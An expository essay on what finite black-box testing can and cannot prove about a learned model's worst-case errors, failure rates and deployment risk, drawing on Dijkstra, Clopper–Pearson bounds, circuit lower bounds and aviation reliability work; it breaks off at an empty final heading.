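# How well finite black-box testing can bound the worst-case failures of a learned model

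## What a black-box test observes and what it might bound

Black-box testing means judging a system by its outputs alone. A tester supplies an input and compares the output with the correct one. Engineers test hardware and ordinary programs this way, and they also test learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The tester can try only finitely many inputs, and the model will meet others in use. What can the results on the tested inputs tell us about the untested ones, and in particular about the worst failures among them?

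In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered testing a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, about 18 quadrillion. Although one multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any sample a tester could run was a negligible fraction of the whole, and might miss entire classes of critical cases. This led to his still-quoted remark that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ..." In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra described an alternative, which was to study a mechanism's structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. A black-box tester can't examine that structure, and so needs some other basis for drawing conclusions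 about untested cases.

### The model, the judge and the budget

Let f be the model and X the set of allowed inputs. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) gives a suitable formal setting, in which the model stays fixed and the tester cannot retrain, modify or inspect it. In each query, the tester gives the model one input and observes only the output. The test budget, m, is the number of queries the tester may make.

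A query becomes a test when a judge compares the model's output with a reference and assigns an error e(x) to the input x. The error may be pass/fail (0 for right, 1 for wrong) or a graded score, such as the distance between the model's number and the correct one. Software engineers call the judge a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

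Someone also has to specify which inputs X contains. Goodfellow and Papernot's *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* makes this the first step of any verification, because a claim about naturally occurring inputs is much weaker than a claim about arbitrary inputs an attacker might craft.

For example, a toy model takes two whole numbers from 0 to 999 and returns their sum, so X contains 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 ordered pairs. The judge is ordinary addition. Requests to add 1,000 and 3, or the words "twelve" and "seven", are outside X, so no result about the million pairs covers them.

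Dijkstra's remark is, strictly, false for a model this small. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that someone can prove a function with finitely many inputs correct by trying them all, and a computer could run a million additions quickly. The toy model becomes instructive when the tester can run only, say, 10,000 tests, which cover one pair in a hundred. Even that is a far larger share of the inputs than anyone can test with the multiplier, let alone with a system that accepts free text.

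The tester can run the 10,000 tests on a fixed list of pairs or on pairs drawn at random. Suppose the model is wrong on exactly one of the million pairs. If a fixed list omits that pair, rerunning the list will never find the fault. If the tester instead draws 10,000 different pairs at random, every pair has a 1 in 100 chance of being included, so the tests miss the fault with probability 0.99 wherever it is. (Drawing with repeats allowed gives (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, which is also about 0.99.) This probability comes entirely from the tester's draw, because the model is wrong on that pair every time.

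The tester may also choose each query based on earlier answers, which is called adaptive testing. For example, after seeing a wrong answer at 500 + 500, the tester would try 499 + 500 and 500 + 501 next. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, distinguishes a "passive" evaluator, who draws m inputs independently from a fixed distribution, from an adaptive one, who may use all earlier queries and answers and may query inputs that the distribution would almost never produce. Both see only the model's outputs. A third kind of evaluator, who inspects the model's parameters, is not doing black-box testing.

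### Three quantities a tester may want to bound

The most demanding target is the worst-case error, the largest error over all allowed inputs, tested or not:

W(f) = max of e(x) over every x in X.

Where X is infinite, mathematicians replace the maximum with a supremum, the smallest number that no error exceeds. For graded errors, they also call this the error in the uniform norm. With pass/fail scoring, W can only be 0 or 1. The adding model with one wrong pair has W = 1, the same as a model that is wrong on all million, so an upper bound below 1 means the model is never wrong. With graded scoring, W also reflects the size of the error. If errors are measured as distance from the correct answer, a model that returns 1,004 instead of 1,003 and is right everywhere else has W = 1. If it returned 0 instead, W would be 1,003.

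The second target is the failure rate, the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution D:

R(f, D) = the probability that e(x) = 1 when x comes from D.

If D is uniform, so that all pairs are equally likely, one wrong pair gives a failure rate of one in a million. The same fault can give a much higher rate under a different distribution. Suppose the model fails only on 0 + 0, and people use it through a web form whose two fields start at zero. If one submission in twenty leaves both fields unchanged, the failure rate is 5%, which is 50,000 times higher. Ten thousand uniform random tests would have a 99% chance of missing the fault, while users would more likely than not hit it within their first 14 submissions.

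Srivastava builds a theory around this gap. It assumes a set of trigger inputs that has a small probability under the evaluation distribution and a larger probability, p, under the deployment distribution. If the average loss is ℓ₁ on the triggers and ℓ₀ elsewhere, the deployment risk is pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's test data contain almost no snow, but its owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. A failure rate measured on the test data may be accurate for those data but would mostly describe conditions this owner seldom drives in.

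The third target is the chance of at least one failure in n future uses. If the uses are independent draws from D, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − R)^n, so

the chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − R)^n.

If R is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 uses, about 63% over a million, and over 99% over five million. This chance is often the number that matters when a single failure would be catastrophic, and it depends on how n compares with m. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, so a failure too rare for the tests to catch can happen daily in use.

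If W = 0, the failure rate is zero under every distribution and no number of uses will produce a failure. A low failure rate usually does not bound W, because the model can still fail completely on some input. The exception is a rate too low to allow even one failing input. The adding model has a million possible input pairs, so its failure rate under the uniform distribution is a whole number of millionths, and a proof that the rate is below one in a million would prove the model perfect. But to have a 95% chance of catching a single wrong pair, the tester must try 950,000 of the million.

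### Certificates and their two sides

A certificate is a bound that is guaranteed, under stated assumptions, to hold either always or with a stated confidence. For the second kind, Wu and colleagues require that, for every model f in the class under consideration, the testing procedure's estimate fall within ε of the true quantity with probability at least 1 − δ. A procedure that is accurate for most models but badly wrong for one that nobody has ruled out does not meet this requirement. Confidence is a property of the procedure, so 95% confidence means that at most one run in twenty would go wrong, whichever model in the class is tested.

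A single failing test is enough to establish a lower bound on the worst case. If the adding model returns 1,004 for 417 + 586, then W = 1 under pass/fail scoring, however many later tests it passes. The tester doesn't need to assume anything about the model's inner workings or the other 999,999 pairs. Upper bounds are harder to establish. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that a tester who has found k failing inputs knows that at least k exist, whereas security requires knowing that at most k exist. Showing this requires an argument that also covers the inputs nobody tried.

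When the target is a failure rate, random sampling from D justifies conclusions about untested inputs, because the tested inputs represent them on average. Averages do not bound the worst case, so for that the tester must assume something that links the model's behaviour on untested inputs to its behaviour on tested ones. If any input-output function is possible, a perfect record on 10,000 pairs is compatible with any answers on the remaining 990,000. Even exhaustive testing requires the mild assumptions that the model will give the same answer tomorrow as it gave today and that the judge is right.

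### When the model's answers are random

The first of those two assumptions fails for most language models in ordinary use, because the software samples each answer from a probability distribution. The same prompt can yield a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time, and each query shows the tester only one sample. The tester wants to know the elicitation probability p(x) of an input x, which Jones and colleagues define as the probability that a sampled output for that prompt shows a given behaviour. They found that many prompts have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, including prompts asking for harmful instructions that the model usually refuses.

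Each of the three targets can be restated in terms of p(x). The worst case becomes the largest p(x) over all allowed inputs, and the failure rate becomes the average of p(x) under D. If the model responds once to each of n particular future prompts, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. Their "worst-query risk" is the largest elicitation probability among n *sampled* prompts, which can be well below the maximum over every prompt that somebody could write.

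Suppose one version of the adding model is always wrong on a single pair and always right on the rest, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of error on every query. Under uniform use, both have the same failure rate and the same chance of a failure in n independent uses. But their worst cases differ by a factor of a million, since the largest p(x) is 1 for the first and 0.000001 for the second. The difference matters to anyone who needs the same sum repeatedly, because the first version could get it wrong every time.

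Randomness in a model's answers weakens the evidence from both correct and wrong answers. One pass over all million pairs would certainly expose the first version, but the second would get through that pass without an error about 37% of the time. A wrong answer from a deterministic model proves that it always fails on that input, while a wrong answer from a random model proves only that p(x) is above zero. To estimate how far above, the tester has to repeat the input, and each repetition counts toward the same limit on queries.

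### When the judge is wrong

So far we have assumed that the judge's verdicts are correct. Barr and colleagues call a judge *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. A reported failure proves a lower bound on the worst case only if the judge is complete, since otherwise the model may have been right and the judge wrong. Passed tests can support an upper bound only if the judge is sound. Barr and colleagues add that a judge that always gives the right answer is available only in the most trivial cases.

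Even in addition, a judge that compares character strings can reject a correct answer, such as "1,003" when it expects "1003". On harder tasks the problem is large. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming tasks in which automated tests serve as the judge. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Because of how OpenAI chose these tasks, that figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but many recorded failures may have been correct solutions. For the related SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken. Mathematics benchmarks contain errors too. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a set of difficult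 mathematics problems, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across its four tiers.

For failure rates one can correct for a faulty judge if one knows how faulty it is. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat the case where one language model judges another. Let TPR be the probability that the judge flags a truly wrong answer, and FPR the probability that it flags a right one. Flags come from both sources, so

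judged failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate.

If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% checks the adding model with its one wrong pair, the judged failure rate is about 1.00009%. In 10,000 random tests the judge will raise about a hundred flags, nearly always all false, and the real fault affects only the fifth decimal place of that percentage. If a judge instead missed half of all wrong answers and never flagged a right one, the judged rate would be half the true rate, and a tester who used it without correcting it could certify a model that fails at twice the stated limit. Feng and colleagues estimate TPR and FPR on a small set of human-labelled answers, then tighten the pass threshold to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates and keep the chance of certifying an unreliable model below a chosen level.

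The correction does not apply to the worst case, because TPR is an average over wrong answers and the adding model has only one. A judge with a high TPR could still miss that answer, and would then pass the model even if the tester tried all million pairs. If the judge is correct addition and the comma problem is fixed, the judge will catch the wrong answer whenever it is tested, so any uncertainty left after 10,000 tests comes from the 990,000 untested pairs.

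## Why passing every test leaves the worst case open

Suppose the adding model passes all 10,000 tests. A model that adds some untested pair incorrectly could have produced the same results, so passing doesn't show that this model adds every pair correctly. Proofs that black-box testing can't bound the worst case usually start from this observation.

### The two-model argument

The argument has three premises:

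1. The tester's verdict depends only on the transcript, which is the list of queries and the model's answers.
2. For a perfect model f and any set of queries that leaves some input out, there is a second model, g, that agrees with f on all those queries and fails on an input outside them.
3. Before testing, the tester has no grounds for ruling g out.

Now run the same test on f and on g. The first query is the same for both, because the tester has seen no answers yet. Both models give the same answer, so even an adaptive tester chooses the same second query, and so on until the budget runs out. The transcripts are identical, and by premise 1 the verdicts are too. "This model never fails" is false of g, and "this model fails somewhere" is false of f. The tester can decline to give a verdict, but then f goes uncertified although it is perfect. (If the models' answers are random, the two transcripts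 have the same probabilities instead of being identical, and the argument still works.)

For the adding model, suppose 417 + 586 is not among the 10,000 tested pairs. Let g return 1,004 for that pair and the correct sum for every other pair. Both f and g pass every test, but W(f) = 0 and W(g) = 1. If errors are scored by size, the tests put no upper limit on the worst error, because g could return 0, a billion or any other number for that pair. Testing 417 + 586 would expose this g, but 989,999 pairs would remain untested, and for each of them there is a model that gets only that pair wrong.

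A tester who draws pairs at random seems better placed, since nobody can put the fault outside a list that doesn't exist yet. But the improvement is tiny. Consider the million faulty models that each get exactly one pair wrong, and suppose the tester must certify any of them with probability at most 5%. Let p be the chance that the tester certifies the perfect model. Whenever that happens, at least 990,000 pairs have gone untested, and the same run would also have certified the 990,000 models whose single fault lies on one of those pairs. Averaged over all million faulty models, the chance of certification is therefore at least 0.99p. At least one faulty model does as well as the average, so 0.99p can't exceed 5%, and p is at most 5.05%. For N inputs, m queries and a permitted false-certification rate of α, the same reasoning gives

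p ≤ α / (1 − m/N).

Suppose a tester must limit the chance of certifying a model that gets one pair in a million wrong to 5%. Certifying models at random 5% of the time, without testing them, would meet that limit and give a perfect model a 5% chance of being certified. With 500,000 tests, the tester can raise a perfect model's chance to at most 10%, and with 900,000, to at most 50%. The maximum reaches 100% only at 950,000 tests, the same number needed for a 95% chance of catching a single wrong pair.

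The conclusion holds unless we drop a premise or ask a different question. A tester who can inspect the model's parameters doesn't have to rely on the transcript alone. A tester who knows that the model belongs to some narrow function class may be able to rule out g. If the tester only wants the failure rate under uniform use, mistaking g for f matters little, because their rates differ by one in a million.

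### The same limit for small circuits

The argument holds even if we exclude functions too large for anyone to build. Wu and colleagues use Boolean circuits to show that a limit on size still leaves room for hidden faults. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates (AND, OR and NOT) that turns n input bits into one output bit, and its size is the number of gates. Here the correct output is always 0, so an output of 1 marks a failure. The tester tries to estimate C(f), the number of the 2^n possible inputs on which the circuit f fails, to within M.

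Write T for the test budget, to keep it apart from M. Their Theorem 3.10 states that there is a constant c such that, for all sufficiently large n and every size limit s of at least cn, the following holds. If

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

then no tester making at most T queries can, for every circuit of size at most s, estimate C(f) to within M with probability at least 2/3. This covers testers who choose their queries at random, adaptively, or both.

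The proof uses a randomly chosen model. Each input's bits, read as a binary number, give it a number from 0 to 2^n − 1. If a fair coin lands heads, the model never fails. If it lands tails, the model fails only on a run of 2M + 1 consecutively numbered inputs that starts at a random place.

Take first a tester who makes no random choices. As long as every answer is 0, there is nothing to adapt to, so the tester works through a fixed list of at most T inputs. Each input on the list has a chance of about (2M + 1)/2^n of lying inside the hidden run. The chance that the run contains any of them is at most T(2M + 1)/2^n, and the condition in the theorem keeps this to 1/4. (A run has slightly fewer than 2^n possible starting points, so for very long runs the exact chance can exceed 1/4, but it stays below 1/3 and the theorem still holds.)

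So the tester sees only zeros whenever the coin lands heads, and with probability at least 3/4 when it lands tails. After seeing only zeros, the tester must name one number. The true count is either 0 or 2M + 1, and no number is within M of both. If the tester names M or less, the estimate is wrong whenever the coin landed tails and the tests missed the run, which has probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the tester names anything larger, the estimate is wrong whenever the coin landed heads, which has probability 1/2. Either way, the tester fails with probability at least 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 allowed in the theorem.

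Randomised testers require one more step, known as Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977. A tester who flips coins during testing could flip them all beforehand, which amounts to picking one fixed procedure at random. Every such procedure fails with probability at least 3/8 against the randomly chosen model, so a random pick among them does too. Since the tester fails at least that often on average over the models, it must fail at least that often on some particular model. The averaging over a million faulty adders above was a simpler case of the same reasoning.

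The faulty models are also small enough to belong to the class. A circuit can fail on exactly the numbers from a to a + 2M by checking that its input is at least a and at most a + 2M, and joining the two results with an AND gate. Comparing an n-bit number with a fixed one takes a number of gates proportional to n. Wu and colleagues use a run of consecutive numbers because an arbitrary scattering of failures might need a much larger circuit.

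For n = 100 there are about 1.27 × 10^30 inputs. With M = 0, the tester wants the exact number of failures, and the theorem applies to every budget up to 2^98, or about 3.17 × 10^29 queries. At a billion queries a second, that many would take ten trillion years. With M = 1,000, the tester only has to tell a perfect circuit from one with 2,001 failing inputs. The limit drops to about 1.58 × 10^26 queries, which would still take five billion years. By the same calculation, 10,000 queries on the adding model's million pairs aren't enough to count the failures to within 12, because they would miss every pair in a run of 25 wrong ones about three times in four.

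These query budgets are far larger than the number of bits needed to describe the circuits. A circuit of a few hundred gates can be written down in a few thousand bits, so a few thousand well-chosen queries would identify it if each answer ruled out about half the remaining candidates. But when the fault is a single input, each passed test eliminates only one of the 2^100 places where it could be. Some narrower classes need far fewer queries, and Wu and colleagues give parity functions as an example.

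The theorem also does little to limit testing for common faults. If the hidden run covers 1% of all inputs, the condition becomes T ≤ 25 whatever n is, and a tester can easily make more than 25 queries. The theorem is also about circuits, and Wu and colleagues write only that they expect similar results for neural networks and transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### Is the faulty model too contrived to matter?

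A model that adds correctly on every input except 417 + 586 looks contrived. If realistic models never fail this way, the tester could reject premise 3.

The circuit result answers one version of this objection, that such models must be enormously complicated. For n = 100, the two comparisons and the final AND gate need about 300 gates. A circuit that adds two 50-bit numbers also needs a number of gates proportional to the length of its input, so a tester could exclude the fault by size alone only by knowing the size of the correct adder to within a few hundred gates. In ordinary software the fault is a single extra line. On continuous inputs it corresponds to a bump function, which is zero everywhere except in one small region.

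The theorem proves that such models exist within the class. That is enough to rule out a certificate, which has to hold for every model in the class. The theorem does not show that training tends to produce such models, and we can't determine how likely they are from the size of the circuit.

### Aren't all digital inputs finite?

Computers store inputs in finitely many bits, so a tester could in principle try every input. Premise 2 would then fail, because there would be no untested input on which g could differ, and the tester would need no assumption about the function class.

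The lecture *On the reliability of programs* treats exhaustive testing as the only option for anyone who insists on regarding a mechanism as a black box. In Dijkstra's time, nobody could have tried every input to his example, a multiplier that takes 54 bits. At a billion inputs a second, the job would now take about seven months on one machine, or five hours on a thousand. But each additional input bit doubles the work, and people give learned models inputs much longer than 54 bits.

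| Allowed inputs | Number of inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 | 10^6 | a thousandth of a second |
| Pairs of 27-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^16 | seven months |
| Strings of 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |
| Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10^80 | 3 × 10^63 years |
| Greyscale images, 28 × 28 pixels, 256 shades | about 10^1,888 | more than 10^1,871 years |

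Most of the twenty-word strings are gibberish and most of the images look like static, but the model accepts them all. Testing can sometimes prove a narrower claim. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function that takes a date. A tester can't try infinitely many dates, but can prove that the function works for every date within 10,000 years of today by running about 7.3 million tests. This works because everyone can agree in advance which dates matter. Listing all the sensible prompts is much harder, and the list would still be far too long to test.

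A developer who builds a language model into a product before seeing what its users will type needs the model to be right on any input they might type, including those it will never meet. Dijkstra made the same argument about his computer's multiplier, which would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications over its lifetime. Programmers write instructions in terms of variables, without knowing which values the variables will take. They can do this only if the multiplier would get *any* product right, including the ones it will never compute.

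### What if nobody chose the model to fool the tester?

Under the theorem, a test must succeed on every circuit in the class, as though an adversary picked the model after studying the test. Real models, however, come from training, which is not designed to hide faults.

The proof does not need an adversary who reacts to the tester's plans, however. The coin toss and the random starting point are independent of those plans, and the tester still fails three times in eight. Gaps in testing can also arise without an adversary. Srivastava uses a pair of matching models and Yao's principle to derive a similar limit on estimating deployment risk, and his examples are ordinary. In one, developers evaluate a language model on text with hardly any toxic prompts, and some of its users then write mostly in toxic language.

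The conclusion does depend on the probability assigned to faulty models, which the proof sets at one half. If only one model in a hundred had a hidden fault, a tester who always declared the model perfect would be right 99% of the time without running any tests. Bayesian statisticians express such information as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible model before testing, and then update these probabilities using the test results.

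Suppose the prior probability is 50% that the adding model is perfect and 50% that it gets exactly one pair wrong, with every pair equally likely to be the wrong one. After the model passes tests on 10,000 different pairs, the probability of a fault falls from 50% to 49.7%. If the prior probability of a fault was 0.1%, the same tests lower it to 0.099%. That final probability may be reassuring, but it is low almost entirely because the prior was low.

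Suppose instead that most faults are broad. The model is perfect with probability 50%, is wrong on at least 5% of pairs with probability 49%, and has a single wrong pair with probability 1%. Ten thousand random tests would almost certainly expose a broad fault. If they all pass, the overall probability of a fault drops from 50% to about 1.9%. Nearly all of that 1.9% is the single-pair fault, which has become almost twice as probable because the tests have nearly ruled out broad faults. Finite testing can therefore be very informative given a prior, but only to the extent that the prior already assigns isolated faults a low probability.

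The most direct evidence that isolated faults are rare would be a record of exhaustive tests on similar models. To be 95% confident that fewer than one adder in a thousand has an isolated fault, we would need to test about 3,000 adders from the same training process on every pair of inputs and find no such faults. This is feasible for three-digit addition, but not for models with too many possible inputs to test, which is where we most need a prior. An argument about how training works might be enough instead, but it would have to explain why training avoids isolated faults, not just why it makes them uncommon in the tests.

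Even a well-founded prior supports a different kind of claim from the certificates discussed so far. It supports the claim that few models produced this way have a hidden fault, which is a probability over models. It doesn't guarantee a low chance of error for each model in the class, so a low fault rate across models doesn't protect a buyer who receives a faulty one.

### Testing whether a learning algorithm is stable

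The two-model argument also applies when the black box is a learning algorithm, which turns training data into a fitted model. Statisticians call such an algorithm stable if removing one training example rarely changes its predictions by much. More exactly, it is (ε, δ)-stable at sample size n if, on randomly drawn data, removing one of the n training examples changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with probability at most δ. Some methods for putting error margins around predictions rely on this property, so their users would like to check it.

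Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, let the tester run the algorithm as often as they like, on real, resampled or invented data. The tester must falsely certify an unstable algorithm with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and whatever the distribution of the data. They prove that the chance of certifying an algorithm that really is stable is then at most

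α × ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^κ,

or 1 if this comes out larger. Here δ* is the algorithm's true probability of an unstable prediction, and κ is roughly the number of separate training sets of size n that the available data could fill. Suppose α and δ are both 10% and the algorithm's predictions never change by more than ε, so that δ* is zero. With data for one training set, the tester can certify it at most 11% of the time, hardly better than the 10% available from a lottery. With data for twenty, the ceiling rises to 82%.

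The proof again constructs a near-copy that the tester often can't distinguish from the original. Kim and Barber pick a data value that has zero probability of appearing during the test. They alter the algorithm so that it returns a corrupted model whenever its training data contain that value. They also change the data distribution to give that value a small probability. The altered algorithm is unstable on the altered distribution, but with limited data the tester will often see the same results as before. Requiring the algorithm to return only very simple models, such as linear functions, doesn't help much, because the fault lies in how the algorithm chooses a model, not in the model it returns.

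This construction needs infinitely many possible data values, so that one can always escape the test. Kim and Barber noted that computers round real numbers to finitely many values, and expected a similar limit to hold because no one could try them all, but left the proof to later work. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, supplied it. They give the tester a training budget B, the total number of data points fed to the algorithm over all runs, and let Y be the number of values the quantity to be predicted can take. With N labelled examples available, the chance of certifying a stable algorithm is at most

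α × ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^(N/n) / (1 − B/Y),

provided that B is smaller than Y. The last factor has the same form as the 1 − m/N in the bound for the adding model. If the quantity is a 32-bit number, Y is about 4.3 billion. In the earlier example with data for one training set, a budget of a billion data points raises the ceiling only from 11% to about 14%.

For a yes/no prediction Y is 2, so this bound stops applying almost at once. A similar bound then applies, based on the number of possible values of the input features, and for images that number is again far too large to test them all. Luo and Barber conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method of certifying stability that is valid for every algorithm. As one way forward, they suggest studying algorithms that are only partly black boxes, such as those that construct features with an opaque procedure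 but make predictions from them with a simple regression the tester understands.

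## Bounding how often a model fails

A tester who asks how often a model fails, rather than whether it ever does, can get a certificate from a few thousand tests without assuming anything about the model. The tester must be able to draw test inputs at random from D, the distribution that describes how people will use the model. If D is uniform, a single hidden wrong pair hardly affects the answer.

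### A clean run of random tests

Suppose the tester draws m inputs independently from D and the model passes on all of them. If its true failure rate is R, each test had a 1 − R chance of passing, and the chance of a clean run was

(1 − R)^m.

The higher R is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The tester can therefore pick a small probability δ, say 5%, and rule out every rate that would have made a clean run less likely than that. The highest rate left is the one for which (1 − R)^m equals δ, so the tester announces that

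R ≤ 1 − δ^(1/m).

This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. At 95% confidence, it is very close to 3/m because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. For 10,000 tests and no failures, the exact bound is 0.02995%, and the rule of three gives 0.03%.

The bound holds for any model, however its failures are arranged and however many inputs are possible. The tester's announcement can be false only if the model's failure rate exceeds the bound, and in that case the tester had less than a 5% chance of getting a clean run and making the announcement. Ten thousand clean tests give the same bound for the adding model, with its million pairs, as for a language model that accepts 10^80 different prompts. Wu and colleagues point out that such guarantees need only independent sampling,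 with no assumption about the model's structure. The guarantees also cover models that answer at random, since each test then samples both an input and an answer.

For the adding model, a rate of 0.03% means that up to about 300 of the million pairs could be wrong. If people use a model a billion times, there could still be about 300,000 failures even after 10,000 clean tests. Showing that the expected number of failures is below one would take three billion clean tests. Showing that there will probably be no failures takes even more. For a 95% chance that n future uses all go well, the failure rate must be at most about 0.051/n, and certifying that takes roughly 58 clean tests for every future use.

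Tests can still bound the failure rate when some of them fail, but each failure loosens the bound. The general Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest failure rate at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed is δ. In 10,000 tests, one failure raises the 95% bound from 0.030% to 0.047%. Ten failures raise it to 0.17%, compared with an observed rate of 0.10%.

The certificate covers only one model, tested once on fresh inputs. A model repaired after a fault is a new model and needs new tests. Developers can also mislead themselves by testing several versions and choosing one that passes. Suppose twenty versions each have a true failure rate of 0.03%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the developer releases that version, the usual bound holds with far less than 95% confidence.

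### The largest error in a random sample

When errors have sizes, the tester can record the largest one in the sample. Call it E. It is tempting to treat E as an estimate of the worst case, but what random sampling justifies is a statement about how many inputs are worse. Choose a small fraction ε. If the tester makes at least

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

tests, then with confidence 1 − δ, the error exceeds E on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. For ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives 458.2, so 459 tests are enough.

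To prove this, let q be the smallest number such that at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs have errors no larger than q. This is a quantile of the error, and for ε = 0.01 it is the 99th percentile. A random input has an error strictly below q with probability at most 1 − ε. E, the largest of the m errors, is below q only if all m errors are, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The formula for m makes this at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, E is at least q, and at most a fraction ε of inputs have errors above E.

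For example, a tester tries 459 random pairs on the adding model and finds that the worst answer is off by 2. With 99% confidence, at most 10,000 of the million pairs have a larger error. On those pairs the model might be off by 3 or by a billion. With 10,000 random tests and the same confidence, at most about 460 pairs would have an error larger than the largest in the sample, but those errors could still be any size.

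A quantile depends on how many inputs have large errors, whereas the maximum can depend on just one. If the model's answer to 417 + 586 changes from 1,003 to a billion, the worst-case error W rises to almost a billion, while the 99th percentile stays the same. If errors within 1 of the maximum occurred on at least 1% of inputs, 459 random tests would find one of them with 99% probability, and the tester could bound W by E + 1, where E is the largest error observed. But the tester would have to assume this about the model, because random sampling doesn't establish it.

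### How much testing very high reliability takes

Engineers struggled with the amount of testing these bounds require long before anyone applied them to learned models. The best-known target, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is reasonable, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over a 30-year life.

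In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. Software that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so the first failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, certifying the target at 95% confidence would require running the software for three times as long without a failure.

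The years come from the speed of the system as well as from the target. A flight-control program reads its inputs about ten times a second, so over ten hours it has 360,000 chances to fail, and its failure rate per input must be below 2.78 × 10^−15. A system that acts rarely has a much easier target per input. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion target if each test takes a tenth of a second:

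| How often the system acts | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They thought the lower rows were optimistic, because a system that acts less often usually does more work each time, and someone also has to judge every output. Still, the table shows that the obstacle is the time each test takes. A computer doing a billion additions a second could run the 3.6 × 10^14 tests in the top row on the adding model in 100 hours. For a model that takes a second to answer, the same tests would take more than 1,100 years, even with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

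*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a test. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles. Strictly, the miles can be counted together only if the driving software stays the same throughout.

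That figure assumes the cars have no fatal crashes. If some occur, the tester must estimate the rate from a count, and a count of x events has a relative uncertainty of about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence. Reducing this to 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that a few million miles could show acceptable reliability for injuries, but that test driving alone could not do so for deaths.

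Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not make the flight-control target practical to reach. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one improves reliability only slightly. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

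Another idea was to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. The vote goes wrong only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, this happens on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could check the one-in-a-million figure for each version with a few million tests. But they would also have to show that the failures are independent, which is a claim about joint failures far too rare to observe.

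Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but they actually do so once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

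### What prior belief can add

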